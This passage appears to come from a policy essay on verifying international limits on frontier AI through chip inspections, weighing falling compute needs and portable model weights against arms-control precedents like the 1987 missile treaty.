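If a developer uses 1 percent of its chips for a secret project, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inspectors do not need to read the model, which helps protect trade secrets. But chips already in use lack the feature these checks need, and governments would also have to track chip sales to check that nobody has built a hidden data centre.

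Sceptics reply that hardware controls work only while dangerous models need a great deal of hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about an eighth as many in two years, well below California's threshold. The requirement could fall faster if AI speeds up research. A trained model's weights also fit on a few hard drives, so inspectors cannot find every copy even if they can find data centres.

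The sceptics are probably right about older models. But the largest companies also use cheaper training to build stronger models, so the most capable models may still come from a few companies. Overseeing those companies would give everyone else time to prepare before similar abilities spread. How much time depends on how quickly others catch up and whether thieves can steal the models' weights.

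Rivalry between governments is harder to overcome. The US and China both have leading developers, and each may fear that the other would cheat. Members of the Montreal Protocol could threaten countries that stayed out with a loss of trade, but neither the US nor China is easy to threaten. Rivals have still accepted intrusive checks on weapons. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it.

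Missiles are easier to inspect than germs, because missiles are large and leave a factory by the gate, while a few people can grow germs in an ordinary-looking laboratory. Training a frontier model still takes a site that inspectors could watch, but running a copy may take only a few rented computers. A treaty that relied on inspecting data centres would therefore have to take effect before the model's weights had spread.
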